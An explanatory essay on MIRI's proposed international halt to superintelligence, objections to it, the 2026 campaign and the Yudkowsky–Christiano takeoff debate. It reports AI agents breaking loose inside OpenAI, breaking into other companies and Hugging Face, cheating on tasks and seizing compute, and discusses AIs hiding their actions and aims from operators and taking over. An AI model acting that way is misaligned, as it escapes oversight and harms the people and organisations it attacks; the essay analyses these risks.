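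For this reason, the treaty also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make compliance harder to verify. The research ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper, whereas AI chips come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues would rely on legal prohibitions, interviews and whistleblowers to enforce it.

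### Objections to a halt

Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. They propose it as a long-term goal, offer a version that countries could adopt in stages, and want a text to be ready when leaders decide they need one. They argue that governments should want a treaty because many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and governments already insist on strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely in nuclear power and other industries. Governments may still decline to sign, even with good reason to do so. MIRI also considers waiting risky, because a halt may become impossible to verify as chips spread and AI speeds up research.

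Another objection is that a halt would give governments dangerous powers. Spies would search for chips, the law would ban some kinds of computer science, and two governments would be in charge at first. Scher and colleagues accept that this creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but think the present course is riskier, because advanced AI could give a few people mass surveillance, propaganda and an automated police state. Their comparison is more convincing for future AI than for the tools governments already have, since the treaty would leave today's AI in use.

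The blogger Scott Alexander also wants a global pause, ideally one lasting decades, but worries about what happens without one. In *Against SURA* (2026), he describes a backup plan in which the AI companies that take alignment seriously stop together for as long as their lead over the others allows, perhaps two months or six. They would use the time to have nearly superintelligent AIs do alignment research and then, just before their rivals catch up, release a superintelligence they hope is aligned. Alexander calls this dangerous but can't think of much better if the race continues. He agrees that after ChatGPT a global pause looked more achievable than people had assumed. But he thinks many campaigners now neglect the backup plan, or would ruin it by urging careful companies to stop alone and their staff to resign.

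Scher and colleagues also think a halt would fail if only careful developers stopped, and their treaty is meant to avoid that, but Alexander's complaint about the lack of a backup plan still applies. They think a halt is the only acceptable answer to the risk of AI takeover, and they want it in place before any AI can automate AI research, because superintelligence might then follow within months or a few years. MIRI doesn't want to bet on either of the conditions that Alexander's backup plan requires, which are a period when AI can help with alignment but can't yet take over, and companies recognising that period when they reach it.

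### The campaign in late 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares made the case for a halt to general readers in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As quoted on the forum page *IABIED* (2025), their thesis is about superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", so it does not rule out building one later by better methods. They ask for international control of the chips that could train more powerful AI and an end to published research on more efficient techniques. They suggest that nobody be allowed to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring, an even lower limit than the treaty's. According to MIRI (2025), the book reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list.

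The anniversary review *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January 2026. It also reports that by March Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that could hack as well as a national intelligence agency. According to the review, AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were breaking into other companies by July, and large groups of agents worked together to cheat on their tasks and get hold of computing resources.

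Wider public alarm followed in September. On the 9th, a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the following days, which grew when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. MIRI notes that more than a thousand employees joined the calls.

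A slowdown of this kind is much less than a halt. The historian Niall Ferguson, in *AIpocalypse Now* (2026), quotes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to "slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. Amodei wants outside evaluators working inside every frontier company, common safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Under Amodei's plan, models would keep getting stronger and China would join if it could be persuaded, whereas MIRI's treaty would stop large training runs and include China as a founding member. If Yudkowsky is right about restraint by the leaders, an agreement among these companies would help only if somebody used the extra time to solve alignment.

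In July 2026, six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who earlier co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, proposed a longer delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they want to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year, to give society more time to solve the problems it brings. MIRI does not think this is enough. In *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), it repeated its finding that every governance scenario it had compared, except a halt, carried an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe.

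At the United Nations in September, world leaders called for reining in the race to superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but wrote that the situation was urgent enough to need practical solutions. MIRI has compiled official Chinese statements since 2017 as evidence that China is willing to negotiate. Such statements suggest talks are possible, though supporting international governance is a much smaller commitment than giving up large training runs and admitting inspectors.

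Soares doesn't expect much time for negotiations. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he gave better than even odds that humanity has less than ten years left. He still hadn't named a year, but this was more definite than the book, which refused to say when superhuman AI would arrive.

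## Does the strategy still hold if takeoff is continuous?

Many people who expect gradual progress accept that AI could kill everyone. They disagree with Yudkowsky about the years before that becomes possible, and especially about how much people could learn and do in that time.

### The debate over takeoff

Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and in person in 2011. Their exchange is collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, where *foom* is slang for an AI becoming enormously powerful very quickly. Yudkowsky thought this would take between a few hours and a few years. Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades and each improvement helps with the next. He also expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, which looks less likely now that machine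 learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning.

Paul Christiano became the main defender of gradual takeoff with his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*, although he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. His test for gradual takeoff was whether world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Output now doubles about every twenty-five years. Doubling in four would take growth of about 19% a year, so people would live through several years of obvious upheaval before the most extreme growth began.

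His reason is that when many people work hard to improve something, somebody usually builds a mediocre version before anyone builds an excellent one, and the mediocre version is already useful. He considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception. He doesn't count the rapid rise of humans as an exception, because evolution wasn't selecting apes for their ability to do science, whereas AI companies are trying to make AI useful.

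When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the post, Yudkowsky granted that an earlier, weaker version nearly always exists, but not that it has nearly as much effect. For example, nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Similarly, a small improvement in an AI's ability to conceal its actions could change its behaviour completely. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to behave because its operators might still catch it, but it loses that reason once it can hide everything.

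Yudkowsky also expected regulation to keep useful AI out of much of the economy, while a hostile AI would ignore the rules. He thought world output might grow by about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. Christiano's test could therefore fail even if AI's abilities improved smoothly, because output also depends on how quickly people adopt the technology.

A continuous takeoff can still be too fast for governments to respond in time. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports researcher Tom Davidson's estimate that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. Governments would get plenty of warnings, but a treaty that took five years to negotiate would come too late.

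### What Christiano accepts and rejects

Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*, begins with a long list of agreements. He thinks powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. In his view, AI will more likely take years than decades to go from having a large effect on the world to transforming it beyond recognition, and it could take months. People may not agree about the danger until it is already serious. He also expects companies to be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures won't force them to solve it.

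He even agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that people can't learn much about it beforehand. Researchers can create small examples of alignment failures and test how well they understand what happens inside a model. They can also study deception before an AI is able to deceive them successfully. If they solve deception, they can study the problems it would have hidden, and if they don't, everyone dies anyway. He therefore thinks Yudkowsky's point about half the problems staying hidden makes little difference to humanity's chances.

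Christiano thinks developers can keep training an AI as its intelligence gradually increases, so he doesn't expect them to train a weak AI and then suddenly rely on a much stronger one. Training also rewards impressive work, so it should weed out AIs that hide their abilities. This argument is weaker against hidden aims, because an AI could do impressive work while concealing what it would do with more power.

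Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree sharply about how much AI can help with alignment. Christiano expects AI to suggest ideas, find flaws in them and propose repairs well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can double that pace, he thinks it should also be able to speed up alignment research a great deal. He argues that people could use its proposals without being able to invent them, because in almost every field checking work is much easier than producing it. He accepts that this doesn't guarantee success, since AI might fail at alignment for the same reasons people do.

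He therefore calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. Aligned AIs could reduce the danger in several ways at once, by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly and using resources that a hostile AI could otherwise use to grow. None of these has to be enough alone. Like Critch, he thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how much damage a plan to stop rivals by force would do.

Christiano admitted that stopping the development of powerful AI would be an unusual political success. But he gave restricting computers through ordinary policy better odds than Yudkowsky gave survival by any route. MIRI moved towards Christiano's view when it put policy ahead of research in 2024, though it remained much more pessimistic than he was about the outcome.

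### Danger first or protection first

Soon after *AGI Ruin* came out, one critic listed thirteen of its points (3, 5, 6, 7, 10, 11, 12, 13, 26, 30, 31, 34 and 35) as depending heavily on a discontinuity. They include the claims that alignment must work on the first critical try, that there are no weak pivotal acts, and that developers can't practise on the real task. If the critic was right, a continuous takeoff would undermine most of the argument for a pivotal act.

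Another forum user replied that, even if AI improves smoothly, most of these points depend only on the order in which it reaches two levels of ability. At the danger level, an AI could kill everyone if people lost control of it. At the protection level, people could use AI to stop anyone else from causing such a disaster. The user interpreted Yudkowsky as claiming that AI reaches the danger level first. Points 10 to 12 also hold, because a slightly better AI can be the first one able to kill everyone, and developers can't safely let it try.

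If AI becomes able to kill everyone before it can protect anyone, developers will spend some time between those two capability levels. That period will be longer if the gap between the levels is wider or progress is slower. Rivals may enter it too, and each of them has to get alignment right. The leader can't end the period with a pivotal act, because its AI is too weak for one, and strengthening that AI means working on a system that could already kill everyone. A sudden jump in capability could help if it carried a well-aligned AI past both levels before anyone else reached the first. Without such a jump, people need either alignment methods that every developer will use successfully or a halt before anyone reaches the first level.

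If protection comes first, the fifth premise of the pivotal-act argument is false, since an AI too weak to kill everyone could help prevent a disaster. The best strategy is then to reach the protection level, stop there and use the AI to improve security, monitor computers and work on alignment. A jump would be harmful in this case, because AI might pass both levels before anyone had used the safe period between them. A very fast continuous takeoff could also leave most of that period unused.

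Gradual progress gives developers more practice, but it provides a safe period for using AI defensively only if AI can provide protection before it becomes dangerous. Nobody has shown which will happen first. If protection comes from many small contributions, as Christiano expects, the capability level needed for it is also harder to identify in advance.

The two levels can also change. The critic hoped that people would strengthen their defences as AI improved, so that no single AI could ever kill everyone. The other user doubted that this was realistic. Defenders would have to secure power grids and nuclear weapons and protect people from engineered plagues before a hostile AI could exploit any of them, all while obeying laws and persuading governments to spend money on unfamiliar threats. Armed forces might refuse to give even a friendly AI the access it needed to secure their weapons.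 This objection doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI capability, and it is strongest where attack is much easier than defence.

### Does a halt need a jump?

Suppose AI will become lethal in one of the next ten generations of models, each equally likely, and nobody can tell which. The next generation has a one in ten chance of being lethal. If it turns out to be harmless, the chance rises to one in nine for the generation after it, then to one in eight if that one is harmless too. Making each generation only slightly stronger than the last doesn't remove the danger. A reliable way to identify the last generation before the lethal one would help.

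The case for a halt therefore requires uncertainty about where danger begins and a disaster that people can't undo, but it doesn't require a sudden jump in AI capabilities. MIRI's 2025 draft agreement is consistent with this, since it allows for "months or a few years" between automated AI research and superintelligence, which could describe either a continuous or a discontinuous takeoff.

MIRI's argument against waiting also has to show that people won't recognise or act on a warning in time. Yudkowsky's example in the 2021 debate was COVID-19, which arrived in fairly predictable waves. Governments reacted, but regulators moved slowly, and rich countries didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. He also expected people to misread warnings from AI. If a model began to avoid actions its operators would punish, the operators might congratulate themselves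 on its good behaviour. Christiano expects to learn more from weaker systems, but he admits that agreement may come too late, which supports MIRI's argument.

Those who would wait for warning signs can reply that an early halt would give up AI's help with alignment while the AI was still safe, and would require governments to sign a treaty before most of them believed in the danger. A frightening but limited accident might persuade them to accept inspections they would refuse today. But inspectors would need time to find and register the world's chips, so a government that plans to wait for a warning still needs MIRI's off switch beforehand.

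OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested a version of this approach in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposing that companies track how well their models predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that each company would commit not to pass certain limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants to work on such measures but points out that this one ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. If so, companies could define a limit precisely and still set it at the wrong score.

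The same disagreement came up again in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk magazine, argued that the book's claim that people get only one try depends on a fast takeoff, which the book barely defends. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that a slower takeoff also ends with an AI that could kill everyone, and that methods tested on weaker AI might fail on that one. The philosopher Will MacAskill objected that without a sudden leap, developers could learn from a series of weaker AIs and use them for alignment research. The founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, complained that the theory was almost impossible to test, because its supporters could dismiss good behaviour by any AI still too weak to take over.

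Harms is right that there is a first critical try even if AI improves smoothly. But the chance of succeeding depends on how closely the last harmless AI resembles the first dangerous one, as Collier and MacAskill argue. The book's title is a claim about that chance, so showing that there is a first critical try isn't enough to support it.

### What recent progress suggests

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky found that their forecasts clearly differed on one event, whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the organisers certified Google's result,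 while OpenAI had not officially entered. Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky had won.

The win was weak evidence. Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability Christiano did, so he earned one bit of credit. If AI had failed, Christiano would have earned about an eighth of a bit, or log₂(92/84). Christiano had said a win might raise his estimate of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he had also said it would be little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on proving theorems by machine.

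The result doesn't look much like a jump. Google's AlphaProof had already solved four of the six problems in 2024. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five problems AI solved in 2025 were no harder than some it could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than anything it had solved. The bet supports Yudkowsky's forecast of how soon AI would reach gold, but not his forecast of a discontinuity.

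METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a longer series of measurements. It estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this time is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

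A steady doubling of task length is continuous, so Christiano's side can point to a trend that people can follow and plan around. MIRI can reply that nobody knows what task length corresponds to the danger level. The pace also matters to both sides, because if AI reached the protection level only two doublings before the danger level, the safe period would last about seven months.

The data that Pachocki published show a sharper change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined how badly thirteen OpenAI models predicted text from the company's own code after pretraining, the first stage of training. From 2022 to early 2026, the error on a logarithmic scale fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Their fitted line shows an acceleration rather than a sudden jump in level, but anyone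 who had extrapolated the old trend would still have underestimated how fast the error fell after February.

One less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, so the fast decline might not last. As Mowshowitz notes, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being released almost three years apart, so the measure missed much of the progress between them. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured the error produced the bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader measures of ability show no such break. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

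METR's study of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, provides better evidence about self-improvement. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. This fits Christiano's prediction that AI would gradually get better at improving itself. Progress could still be fast, since METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, and Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

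In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR later investigated. People who expect a continuous takeoff can count the break-in as an early failure that humanity survived and can learn from. MIRI can point out that companies kept building stronger models afterwards.
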